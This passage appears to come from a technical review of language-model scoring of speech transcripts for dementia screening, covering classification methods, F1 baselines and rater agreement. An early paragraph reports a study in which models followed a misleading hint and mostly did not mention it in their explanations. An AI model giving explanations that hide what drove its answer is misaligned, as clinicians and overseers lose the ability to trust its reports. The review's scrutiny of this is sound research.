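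Requiring a model to quote its evidence doesn't ensure that its answer depends on the quotations. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, required three commercial models from 2025 to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. Blanking out a quoted passage changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This doesn't prove that the quotations were irrelevant in the other cases, because a model with several good reasons for an answer can give the same answer when one is removed.

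In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A scoring prompt should therefore leave out the diagnosis, the MMSE score and the reason for referral. Otherwise the model could base its ratings on those details while its explanation cites the speaker's pronouns.

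There is also evidence that a model's explanations contain some real information about how it decides, even if they are incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted how another model would behave. For the best-performing models, reading the other model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Some kinds of stated evidence also seem more trustworthy than others. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, grouped a model's explanations of ADReSS recordings by the evidence they mentioned. Among the common types, the model's classifications were most often right when it cited repeated words or self-corrections, and least often when it cited narrative coherence. This fits the pathologists' complaint that Claude misjudged the order of events. Repeated words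 are also easier to find in the transcript than coherence, which has to be judged from the whole description.

Highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier is a common alternative to written reasons, but it has similar problems. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) highlighted these words for a BERT-based system that classified 83% of ADReSS test speakers correctly. Many of the highlighted words were ordinary picture vocabulary or leftovers from transcription. Masking them had little effect on the predicted probability of dementia, or moved it in the wrong direction.

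A developer can edit transcripts to test the explanations a model gives for its rubric ratings. If the model rates semantic categories as moderately impaired and quotes "those things", the developer can replace the phrase with "the cookies" and score both versions several times. The average rating should improve. If it doesn't, the developer can correct every passage the model quoted, in case one of the others was enough to support the rating. Changing "hafta" to "have to" should leave all seven ratings unchanged.

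## Predicting impairment directly from the transcript

A language model can label a transcript directly, for example as "impaired" or "healthy", without first rating it on a rubric. Rubric ratings still have to be turned into a decision. Xu and colleagues used a separate classifier for that step and reached 85% accuracy on ADReSS.

### Routes to a label

The simplest method is a zero-shot prompt, in which the developer describes the task, pastes in the transcript and asks the LLM for a label. A few-shot prompt also includes example transcripts with their correct labels.

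In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on many labelled transcripts, adjusting its weights until it tends to produce the right label. Most developers adjust only a small set of added weights, which makes the model less likely to memorise the training transcripts.

Another approach is to turn each transcript into a list of numbers and train a small classifier on the lists. The list can be an embedding, which a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can also consist of hand-built features, such as the number of pauses per 100 words.

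| Route | Labelled transcripts needed | What a clinician can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None, except for testing | The instructions and the model's stated reason |
| Few-shot prompt | A handful, often chosen from a larger set | The same, plus the examples |
| Fine-tuned LLM | About 100 or more | The label, and sometimes a probability |
| Embedding and classifier | About 100 or more | A probability |
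| Hand-built features and classifier | About 100 or more | Each measurement and its weight |

Some systems combine these approaches. In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, an LLM writes comments on four aspects of the speaker's language, and a small classifier receives embeddings of both the transcript and the comments. A clinician can read the comments but can't see how the classifier used them.

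A fine-tuned LLM can give reasons too, but *Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on small datasets can lead a model to cite cues that aren't in the speech.

### A baseline for F1 scores

Many of these studies report an F1 score, which combines missed patients and false alarms into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

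$TP$ is the number of impaired people the system flags, $FP$ the number of healthy people it flags and $FN$ the number of impaired people it misses. A perfect system scores 1.

A system that can't tell patients from controls can still get an F1 of 0.66 on the ADReSSo test set, which has 35 patients and 36 controls. If it flags everyone, it finds all 35 patients and wrongly flags all 36 controls, which gives an F1 of 70/106. F1 scores on this test set therefore mean little unless they are well above 0.66.

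### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, published in JMIR AI. They tested nine text-only LLMs on ADReSSo, using automatic transcripts with the clinician's speech removed. They trained on transcripts from 116 people, chose their settings on another 50 and tested on the official test set of 71.

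For the few-shot prompts, they compared four ways of choosing the examples. Three of them rely on the cosine similarity between embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, which is close to 1 when two texts are very alike:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The researchers compared four ways of choosing training transcripts to use as examples in the prompt. They picked the transcripts most like the one being classified, those least like it, those closest to the average of each group (typical transcripts), or a random selection. Typical transcripts gave the best test result for five of the nine models. Random examples helped little. A few-shot prompt may contain only six transcripts, but choosing six typical ones required a pool of 116 labelled transcripts, so this approach needed about as much labelled data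 as fine-tuning.

These are the F1 scores for the six models that the paper compares both ways:

| Model | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The scores in the few-shot column are slightly inflated, because each is the model's best result among the four selection methods on the test set itself. The other three models also did well with few-shot prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash reaching 0.81, LLaMA 405B 0.80 and DeepSeek-R1 0.79.

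Fine-tuning helped the small models most. LLaMA 3B rose from 0.73 to 0.83, level with the large commercial models. It can run on a clinic's own computer, which matters where privacy rules keep recordings on site. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.83 and the best few-shot model 0.81, a gap equivalent to classifying one or two people differently.

MedAlpaca's F1 of 0.06 seems to reflect trouble writing the label rather than detecting impairment. When the researchers replaced its text output with a classification head, which chooses between the two labels, its F1 rose to 0.81. The same change slightly lowered the scores of the models that had already done well.

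Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA 8B did no better than flagging everyone as impaired. The paper gives its F1 in this setting as 0.65 in the abstract and 0.55 in the results. Asking the model to imagine a discussion among three experts, including a speech-language pathologist, raised the score to 0.71, but similar prompting made LLaMA 3B perform worse.

The researchers also added written explanations to the examples. With explanations from LLaMA 405B, LLaMA 3B's F1 on the 50 validation speakers rose from 0.64 to 0.78. On the test set, its best score with explanations from any source was 0.66, below the 0.73 it reached without them, so choosing a prompt by validation results alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

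Fine-tuned LLaMA 8B missed 7 of the 35 patients and wrongly flagged 6 of the 36 controls, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. GPT-4o also missed 7 patients and wrongly flagged 8 controls. Four patients were missed by both models. Two of GPT-4o's false alarms came from faulty transcripts. One recording had noise and overlapping speech. The other was clear, but the speech recogniser failed and produced no transcript. A screening system should reject empty transcripts before they reach a model.

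Taherinezhad and colleagues report scores for fine-tuned models with narrow 95% intervals, such as 0.83 ± 0.01. These intervals measure only the variation across five training runs tested on the same 71 people. The uncertainty from testing different people is much larger. For a sensitivity of 28 out of 35, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 90%.

### BERT against larger models

BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, yet it often does as well as an LLM. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2025), in *Automated Detection of Early‐Stage Dementia Using Large Language Models*, compared several models on Pitt descriptions:

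| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 95% |
| LLaMA-2 | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% |

BERT's 86% and 95% are among the best figures for this task, but they are hard to judge because they come from a conference abstract with few details. It doesn't give the number of test speakers or specify whether each person's recordings were kept together in either the training set or the test set. It also doesn't specify which models were trained on Pitt and which were only prompted. If BERT was trained and GPT-4 was not, the table compares training with prompting more than it compares the two models. The title refers to early-stage dementia, but most Pitt patients were well past that stage.

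Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), from the same Columbia University group as Taherinezhad, give a fuller account in *LLMCARE*, using the same ADReSSo split. They tested ten BERT-type models, and BERT itself did best, with an F1 of 0.83 when they retrained only its last layer. Retraining every layer often made models worse, a sign of overfitting to 116 people. Versions of BERT trained on medical text also did worse, probably because clinical notes are so different from spoken descriptions of a picture.

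They also trained a classifier on 110 hand-built features, such as vocabulary variety, word repetition and fillers. Its F1 was 0.81 on the validation speakers but 0.67 on the test speakers, about the same score as flagging everyone. Adding these features to BERT raised its test F1 by less than 0.01.

### Synthetic transcripts as training data

With only 116 training transcripts, Zolnour and colleagues fine-tuned five LLMs to generate more Cookie Theft descriptions in the style of healthy or impaired speakers. They added these to the training data for their combined classifier (BERT plus hand-built features) and tested it only on real transcripts.

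| Synthetic transcripts added | F1 with MedAlpaca's | F1 with GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| As many as the real ones | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| Twice as many | 0.857 | 0.808 |
| Three times as many | 0.819 | 0.80–0.82 |

The benefit is doubtful. The gain from 0.833 to 0.857 amounts to about two people, and the researchers found the best amount of synthetic text by comparing results on the test set. The area under the curve hardly moved, from 0.895 to 0.896, so the classifier ranked people by risk about as well as before. Any improvement came mostly from a change in where the cut-off between the groups fell, and moving the cut-off directly might have had the same effect without synthetic text.

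The generated transcripts will also probably add little, because the LLMs learned from the same 116 people. They could rearrange what those people said but had no new patients to learn from. The fine-tuning prompts also told them what to imitate, such as "repetition and filler words" for impaired speakers, so the classifier may then learn a caricature of dementia. *Generating Alzheimer's narratives using large language models* gives an example from a small GPT-2 model, in which the simulated patient says "Boy taking cookies … stool tipping … water running". The grammar is broken, but the speaker names three of the main events in the picture, which many real patients don't do.

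### A classifier with eight visible weights

Hand-built features are attractive because a clinician can see what the classifier uses. In *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026) started with 13 such features from Pitt transcripts. They added 30 scores obtained by compressing each transcript's embedding, then used a method that sets most weights to zero. Eight inputs remained: pause rate, the numbers of nouns and adverbs, and five of the compressed scores. The researchers named these five scores based on their associated keywords, with labels such as "Drift and Hesitation" and "Concise Scene-Setting".

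The area under the curve was 0.858. Sensitivity was 90% and specificity 65%, but the researchers chose the cut-off on the test set to reach 90% sensitivity, so sensitivity could be lower in new patients. They also don't mention keeping each person's transcripts in the same set when they split the 552 transcripts from 266 people.

They conclude that the model outperforms the MMSE, for which they quote an area under the curve of about 0.79, but that figure doesn't come from their own participants. In their sample, MMSE scores averaged 29.1 for controls and 19.9 for patients. Given the reported spread, and assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, the MMSE would separate these groups with an area of about 0.98. That result may be partly circular, since the MMSE may have influenced the diagnoses, but the speech model did not outperform the MMSE in this sample.

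The published weights also look odd. Pause rate has a weight of −0.30, noun count +0.30 and "Drift and Hesitation" +0.22. If positive weights point towards dementia, frequent pauses count towards health and nouns towards dementia, but if positive weights point towards health, so do drifting and hesitating. Such reversals can happen when inputs overlap, because each weight describes the effect of one input with the others held fixed. A clinician who read the weights one by one would be misled, although an embedding classifier has no weights that a clinician could interpret this way at all.

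### Telling MCI from dementia and from health

All the results so far come from separating healthy people from patients, most of whom had clear dementia. Braun and colleagues set a harder task, using the PARLO corpus. They asked Mistral 3.1, an open model from 2025 that accepts images, to sort 189 people into healthy, MCI and dementia groups. The zero-shot prompt contained the mountain picture, a list of eight things it shows and a Whisper transcript of the person's description.

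The measure of success was average recall, the share of each group that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the three groups. Guessing gives 33.3%.

| Transcript given to the model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 42.7% |
| Describing the picture | 45.6% |
| Reading the story, then retelling it from memory | 59.3% |
| Describing the picture, then recalling it from memory | 66.0% |

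The description alone was only 12 points better than guessing and three points better than reading aloud, where people don't choose their own words, so the transcript can show little beyond reading slips and recognition errors. Asking people to describe the picture again from memory, after a distraction, added 20 points.

The model had the most difficulty with MCI, often labelling people with MCI as having dementia when it was given only the description. That mistake matters less in screening, because either label leads to a referral. Average recall across the three groups therefore makes the model look worse than a simple test of impaired versus healthy might, unless it also labelled many healthy people as impaired.

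The improvement from recall makes sense, because describing a picture in full view hardly tests recent memory. But the study's design probably exaggerates the benefit. The controls had to score normally on a battery that includes memory tests, and the patients all had Alzheimer's disease rather than another cause of MCI. The model also received twice as much speech when recall was included. Having participants describe a second picture in full view would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra speech rather than from memory.

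A trained model may do better than a prompted one, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Cui and colleagues trained a speech model on recordings from 166 people in Beijing, sorted into the same three groups by cognitive test scores. When trained on each task separately, the model correctly classified 55% of people from their descriptions of an adapted Cookie Theft picture and 51% from their descriptions of a drawing of a New Year dinner. It classified 64% correctly when they talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

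The Delaware corpus, part of DementiaBank, contains 99 people with MCI and 106 controls, so flagging everyone would give an F1 of about 0.65. Taherinezhad and colleagues reached 0.82 with a fine-tuned GPT-4o, labelling each person by majority vote across five speaking tasks, including retelling Cinderella. Zolnour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on three of the tasks and got 0.67. Their combined classifier reached 0.68, or 0.73 with synthetic transcripts, and its area under the curve was between 0.63 and 0.70. Each test set had only 41 people, so chance could account for some of the difference between the papers.

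A developer who wants to detect MCI should therefore not rely on the description alone. Taking the picture away and asking the person to describe it again from memory a few minutes later adds a memory test and needs no new materials.

### What makes a description sound impaired

When an LLM labels a transcript without task-specific training, it relies on its existing associations with dementia. Peled-Cohen and colleagues studied these associations in 514 Pitt descriptions, 283 of them from people with a diagnosis. They asked 27 people with no expertise in dementia to judge by intuition whether each speaker was healthy, with ten people judging each description. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same. The study used the majority judgment in both cases.

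The lay judges identified 57% of the impaired speakers and the LLMs 60%. Both groups made more misses than false alarms. The published proportions imply that the LLMs wrongly flagged about one in five healthy speakers and the lay judges more than one in four. The lay judges agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.28, compared with 0.47 for the LLMs).

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers used the 38 yes-or-no questions described earlier to fit separate statistical models to the diagnoses, the lay judgements and the LLM judgements. Vague language was associated with dementia in all three models, but otherwise the cues linked to the judgements differed from those linked to the diagnoses.

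Lay judges treated short sentences as a sign of health, perhaps because they read as clear and confident, but short sentences were associated with a diagnosis. When asked afterwards what had guided them, the judges most often mentioned repeated ideas and disfluencies (hesitations, fillers and false starts), but neither had a significant effect on their answers.

Disfluencies multiplied the odds that an LLM would label a transcript "dementia" by about nine, while a rich vocabulary cut the odds to about a quarter. Emotional expression and remarks about what the characters were thinking also influenced the labels, although neither was significantly linked to the diagnosis in this analysis.

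The most worrying pattern appeared in 88 descriptions where the LLM classifications differed from both the lay judges' and the diagnosis. In these, the LLMs always classified the speaker as "healthy" if the transcript lacked any one of disfluencies, hesitations, repeated ideas or grammatical errors. A patient who speaks smoothly but says very little could therefore be classified as healthy. Automatic transcription makes this more likely, because standard Whisper deletes nearly all the fillers that an LLM could otherwise detect.

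The analysis probably overstates how well these cues explain the LLMs' judgements. GPT-4o answered the 38 questions and was also one of the three judges, so how it identifies a "disfluency" influenced both its answers and its judgements.

### Newer models

Most of the LLMs in these comparisons have since been replaced. GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2025 or earlier, and LLaMA-2 from 2023. Current models are far more capable in general, but the 2026 studies provide little evidence that prompting alone now works as well as training on this task.

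Cui and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled examples and tested it on a merged set of ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings. *ADReasoner* (2026) tested GPT-audio-1.5, which takes sound as input, on Pitt with no examples. Wang and colleagues did the same with the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni on ADReSS. Each study also tested trained systems on the same recordings.

| Study | Prompted model | Accuracy | Trained system | Accuracy |
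|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | Qwen3-8B, from transcripts | 80% |
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | Kimi-Audio, from sound | 89% |
| *ADReasoner* | GPT-audio-1.5 | 66% | ADReasoner | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | 52% | Classifier on Qwen2.5-Omni's internal values | 88% |

The last row is the most informative because both results come from the same LLM. Its answers were close to chance, but a small classifier trained on its internal activations did well. The model had encoded the relevant differences between speakers but could not use them to produce the correct label. This may also explain why fine-tuning on so few transcripts helps so much, since the model mainly has to learn which differences matter.

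Wang and colleagues also found that most of the useful information was in the words. Classifiers built on Qwen models had an area under the curve of 0.63 from sound alone, 0.85 from text alone and 0.89 from both. But a much simpler system that combined BERT with Whisper's representation of the sound reached 0.94, about the same as their best LLM system.

These studies don't show how well the best current models could do. Several of the prompted models are small or more than a year old. The JMIR AI comparison found that results depend heavily on the examples in the prompt, so a weak result may also reflect a weak prompt. *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* gave an LLM two examples per group, got 71% accuracy on its training data and abandoned the approach. Tests of newer models should use well-chosen examples and run a fine-tuned BERT on the same speakers,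 since BERT takes little compute to train and is still hard to outperform.

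## Measuring agreement and repeatability

A score can separate patients from controls on average and still be too unstable to use for one person. If a woman mentions 14 content units in March and 11 in June, her clinician needs to know whether her speech has changed or the difference is measurement error. Developers have to test four kinds of consistency separately.

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
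|---|---|---|
| Do two raters agree? | The rater, human or model | The transcript |
| Does a model repeat itself? | Only the run | The transcript, model and prompt |
| Does a person score the same on another day? | The description | The person and the scoring method |
| Does a new model version score like the old one? | The model version | The transcript and prompt |

Rerunning a model on stored transcripts is the cheapest of these tests, but it answers only the second question.

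### Correlation, error size, ICC and kappa

Suppose a clinician and a program count content units in six descriptions, and the program misses two units in each. Anyone with fewer than 11 units is flagged.

| Speaker | Clinician's count | Program's count | Clinician's result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | Flagged | Flagged |
| B | 8 | 6 | Flagged | Flagged |
| C | 11 | 9 | Cleared | Flagged |
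| D | 12 | 10 | Cleared | Flagged |
| E | 14 | 12 | Cleared | Cleared |
| F | 16 | 14 | Cleared | Cleared |

The two sets of counts have a correlation of 1 because they rise and fall together, yet the program flags twice as many people.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between two scores, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

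Here it is 2 units. The average difference with its sign kept is −2, so the program always errs in the same direction. Kleiman uses the term slightly differently, for the number of wrong answers per transcript. He counts one undeserved credit and one missed credit as two errors, although the speaker's total is still correct.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between people with all the variation in the scores:

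$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unwanted}}}$$

In the example, differences between speakers have a variance of 16, and the constant gap between clinician and program adds 2. The absolute-agreement ICC is therefore 16/18, or 0.89. A consistency ICC ignores constant gaps and would be 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both forms when there is a bias, since a difference between them is a sign of bias.

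Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They apply these labels to the whole confidence interval and warn that an ICC can be low because the people tested are very similar. If speakers A and B are removed from the example, the ICC falls from 0.89 to 0.71, although the program's error stays the same.

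Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as flagged and cleared:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. The clinician and the program agree on four of six speakers, so $p_o$ is 0.67. Since $p_e$ is 0.44, kappa is only 0.40.

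Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same answer. Suppose two raters check 25 transcripts for a mention of the boy in the picture. Both give credit for 23, and each rater alone gives credit for one of the other two. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe separate measures of agreement on positive and negative answers. Here these would be 96% and zero, which shows that the raters never agree on who left the boy out.

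Constant bias also occurs in practice. *The Reliability and Clinical Validation of Automatically-Derived Verbal Memory Features* compares software with clinicians on a word-learning test. The software missed an average of seven words per person, and more than 14 for 13 of the 138 people. The ICC was still 0.87, but its confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 0.95, probably because of the undercount.

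### Three people compared with three runs of one model

Kleiman reports an ICC of 0.35 for his three human raters and 0.89 to 0.96 for the five LLMs, and concludes that the LLMs were much more consistent. But the human figure measures agreement between different people, while each LLM figure measures agreement between reruns of the same model, so they aren't comparable. A fairer test would have each person score the transcripts again some weeks later, or treat the five LLMs as five raters.

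Human raters can do much better than 0.35. For *Spoken discourse in episodic autobiographical and verbal short-term memory in Chinese people*, a second examiner scored 10 personal narratives and 15 picture descriptions, and the original examiner scored them again after two months. Most of the ICCs were good to excellent, both between the two examiners and between the original examiner's two sets of scores.

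Kleiman's low figure is also puzzling because his raters were accurate, averaging 1.2 errors in 22 answers. He probably calculated the ICC from the number of errors in each transcript instead of the speaker's total score. He doesn't specify which he used, but the published averages and spreads of the raters' error counts, together with the F statistic, give exactly 0.347. Total scores would have given a much higher ICC, about 0.9 if the speakers' true totals had a standard deviation of three units.

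Measured agreement depends heavily on which quantity is compared. Suppose two raters score a full description with 15 units and a sparse one with 6. The first rater makes one mistake, on the full description, and the second makes one, on the sparse description. Their totals are almost identical, so an ICC for totals would be close to 1. But their error counts, 1 and 0 for the first rater and 0 and 1 for the second, disagree completely.

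An ICC for error counts therefore measures whether raters make errors on the same transcripts. The low human value means that the three people mostly made errors on different transcripts, so when their scores are combined, two raters can outvote a mistake made by the third. If Kleiman calculated the LLM figures in the same way, the high values mean that each model made about the same number of errors on the same transcripts in every run. This would explain why taking the median of three runs barely improved accuracy. Llama 3 had the highest ICC of the five models, 0.96, and also made the most errors.

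The published figures also describe the average of three raters or three runs, although Kleiman recommends using a single run. The ICC for an average of $k$ scores is related to the ICC for one score by

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Working backwards from the reliability of averaged scores gives estimates of about 0.15 for one human rater and 0.73 to 0.89 for one LLM run. The human estimate is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the three-rater average runs from −0.30 to 0.69. The LLMs score consistently across repeated runs, which helps when several clinics need to score in the same way. However, Kleiman's comparison doesn't establish that they are more repeatable than a trained person who scores the same transcript twice.

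Readers can't interpret an ICC without knowing its form. Xu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.63 for the eight pathologists who rated their agreement with Claude's output, but don't give the form. If 0.63 describes one pathologist's ratings, the eight agreed moderately well. If it describes the average of all eight pathologists' ratings, the ICC for one pathologist is only about 0.18.

### The same person on another day

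Xu and colleagues also compared ratings from two visits by people whose diagnosis had not changed. These are the ICCs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best model:

| Rating | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of information | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Semantic categories | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| General cognition and perception | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Structural language and speech | 0.50 | 0.45 |
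| Mental state language | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Causal and temporal relations | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Referential cohesion | 0.41 | 0.43 |

On the Pitt recordings, the intraclass correlations (ICCs) for manual transcripts are poor to moderate by Koo and Li's labels, and those for automatic transcripts are all poor. GPT-4o's ICCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 on manual transcripts and from 0.23 to 0.41 on automatic ones. The small LLaMA model's ICCs never exceeded 0.19. On manual W-ADRC transcripts, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.56, but few people in that sample had two recordings.

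The paper gives one ICC per rating, apparently for patients and controls together, so the difference between the groups raises it. A rating that separated two equal-sized groups as well as Claude's salience rating does, but was random within each group, would still have an ICC of about 0.25. Removing the difference between the groups lowers the ICC for salience from 0.55 to about 0.40.

Xu and colleagues argue that scores vary too little between visits to obscure the difference between patients and controls. They cite the within-subject coefficient of variation, which is the typical variation in a person's scores divided by that person's average. It was 0.45 for Claude's salience rating. For a speaker with the impaired group's average rating of 1.57, that is about 0.7 of a severity level, while the group averages differ by 0.97. Large groups can still be compared despite this much variation,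 but it makes one person's rating from a single visit very uncertain.

A low coefficient of variation isn't necessarily good. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient for salience was only 0.10 because it rated nearly everyone about 2, with averages of 1.87 for healthy speakers and 2.08 for impaired ones. The ratings were steady, but their ICC of 0.19 means they contained little stable information about individuals.

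Stegmann and colleagues report an ICC of 0.73 for semantic relevance, the number of picture elements mentioned divided by the number of words. This doesn't prove that an automatic count is more repeatable than a rubric, because their dataset included 319 recordings made about a week apart, while people in the Pitt corpus typically came back after a year. A ratio can also register small differences that a four-level rating can't.

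Even 0.73 leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Stegmann and colleagues put the standard error of measurement, the typical error in a single score, at 0.04. Scores from two sessions must therefore differ by more than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.04$, or about 0.11, for the change to be unlikely to be due to chance. Healthy people tested in a clinic averaged 0.18, so a typical person's score would have to fall by about 60% to cross that threshold. The setting may matter too, since a similar group tested at home averaged 0.21. A clinic that switches a patient to home testing could mistake that difference for improvement.

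Conventional tests also vary between sessions. In *Validating virtual administration of neuropsychological testing in Parkinson disease*, 35 people took a set of tests twice, three to seven days apart. The ICC was 0.61 for the MoCA and 0.69 for a picture-naming test. Speech measures differ widely in repeatability. *Using Digital Speech Assessments to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Impairment* reports correlations between scores one month apart of 0.83 for word-finding difficulty, 0.69 for information units, 0.53 for grammatical complexity and 0.38 for coherence.

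### Real change and practice

Scores can differ between two visits because the person has changed. Patients in the Pitt corpus could keep the same Alzheimer's diagnosis from one year to the next while their speech got much worse. Some people decline faster than others, which lowers both the absolute-agreement ICC and the consistency ICC, whereas a uniform decline would lower only the absolute-agreement ICC. Xu and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate how repeatable the ratings would be over a week or two.

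A shorter interval between tests reduces real change but makes practice effects more likely, because people may remember the picture or know what to expect. In *Examining the stability of dementia‐relevant speech measures in a high‐frequency picture description* (2025), Robin, van den Berg and colleagues asked 50 cognitively unimpaired Dutch speakers to describe two pictures a day for five days, one that stayed the same and one that changed daily. People tended to produce more words as the days went on, whether or not the picture changed, so some of the practice effect came from familiarity with the task.

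Practice may also help healthy people more than patients. *Clinical utility of the cogstate brief battery in identifying cognitive impairment* reports that average memory scores on a computerised test rose over four monthly sessions, from 99.9 to 104.6 in healthy people and from 73.4 to 75.2 in people with Alzheimer's disease. If practice affects picture description scores similarly, a cut-off based on first attempts would be too lenient for people who have taken the test several times. A patient's practice gain could also hide a real decline.

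Using a new picture each time prevents people from repeating their earlier descriptions, but pictures differ in difficulty and content. In *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons*, 16 speech measures correlated at about 0.65 on average between picture tasks. The average correlation was almost the same for people with MCI and people without impairment.

Collecting more speech makes scores more stable. ICCs across the five days in Robin and colleagues' study ranged from 0.22 to 0.92 for ten selected measures, and averaging the two pictures gave the highest values. *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* reports ICCs of at least 0.75 for measures of sound and pausing when researchers averaged several days of speech and repeated the procedure two to three weeks later. The formula for averages predicts that the reliability of Claude's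 salience rating on automatic transcripts would rise from 0.43 for one description to 0.60 for two and 0.75 for four, assuming that chance variation in one description is unrelated to chance variation in the next. Four descriptions of average English length would take less than five minutes of speech.

### Agreement that depends on severity

Pooling people with very different levels of impairment can overstate agreement for the people who matter most in screening. In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun and colleagues automated the scoring of seven spoken tasks from a German test of memory and attention. The tasks included naming objects, recalling them later and reading out numbers, but not describing a picture. The table gives the correlations between the software's scores and experts' scores.

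| Group | People | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts | After task-specific fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| MCI | 44 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Dementia | 46 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Everyone | 158 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The software's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.77 overall, but at only 0.51 among unimpaired people. This matters because a screening programme tests mostly unimpaired people, and errors in their scores produce false positives.

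The correlation is lower in the unimpaired group partly because its scores span a narrow range, which would reduce the correlation even if the errors were no larger. This probably explains much of why it was only 0.70 with manual transcripts. But switching to transcripts from automatic speech recognition lowered the correlation by another 0.19 in the unimpaired group, compared with 0.04 for MCI and 0.05 for dementia.

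Some of the agreement in the dementia group came from how the software handled missing answers. If it found no valid number or letter in a transcript, it treated this as no response and assigned the maximum time of 60 seconds. That was often about right for severely impaired people, many of whom used the full minute, but badly wrong when the recogniser had garbled a fast reader's speech. In the memory tasks, people who recall very little also say fewer words that the recogniser could get wrong.

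If a patient says almost nothing about a picture, a human and a program will both count almost no content units, so they will agree whether or not the program works well. When a healthy speaker mentions 15 units, the program could miss any of them. Researchers who include many nearly silent patients will therefore get a high correlation between the two counts without learning much about how the program handles ordinary descriptions.

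The fixes included the restricted recogniser for the letter-reading task and an LLM that removed objects the patient had said were not there. All the correlations may be somewhat too high, because Braun and colleagues chose the best audio preparation separately for each task and group. They also pooled the seven tasks, so differences between tasks may account for some of the agreement.

A high correlation within one task doesn't guarantee small errors either. In their later study of the same test, Braun and colleagues timed people reading letters aloud. With the small Whisper model, the software's times correlated with the experts' at 0.92 but were typically off by 5.5 seconds on a 60-second scale.

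Pooling affects ICCs in the same way. In the *Cogstate* study, the memory score had an ICC of 0.95 across all participants, but 0.78 in healthy people, 0.86 in MCI and 0.91 in Alzheimer's disease.

### When the model changes

Commercial providers update their models and typically withdraw old versions within 6 to 12 months, according to Kleiman. A clinic that follows patients for several years will therefore have to change models repeatedly. Neither Kleiman nor Xu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model on the same transcripts, so their results don't show how much scores would shift after an update.

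Differences between models give some idea of how much scores could shift when a model is updated. On the same manual transcripts, healthy speakers received an average salience rating of 0.60 from Claude, 0.96 from GPT-4o and 1.87 from GPT-4o-mini. A clinic that chose a cut-off for Claude and kept it after switching to GPT-4o would flag many more healthy people. Two versions of the same model would probably differ less, but a clinic can't assume so.

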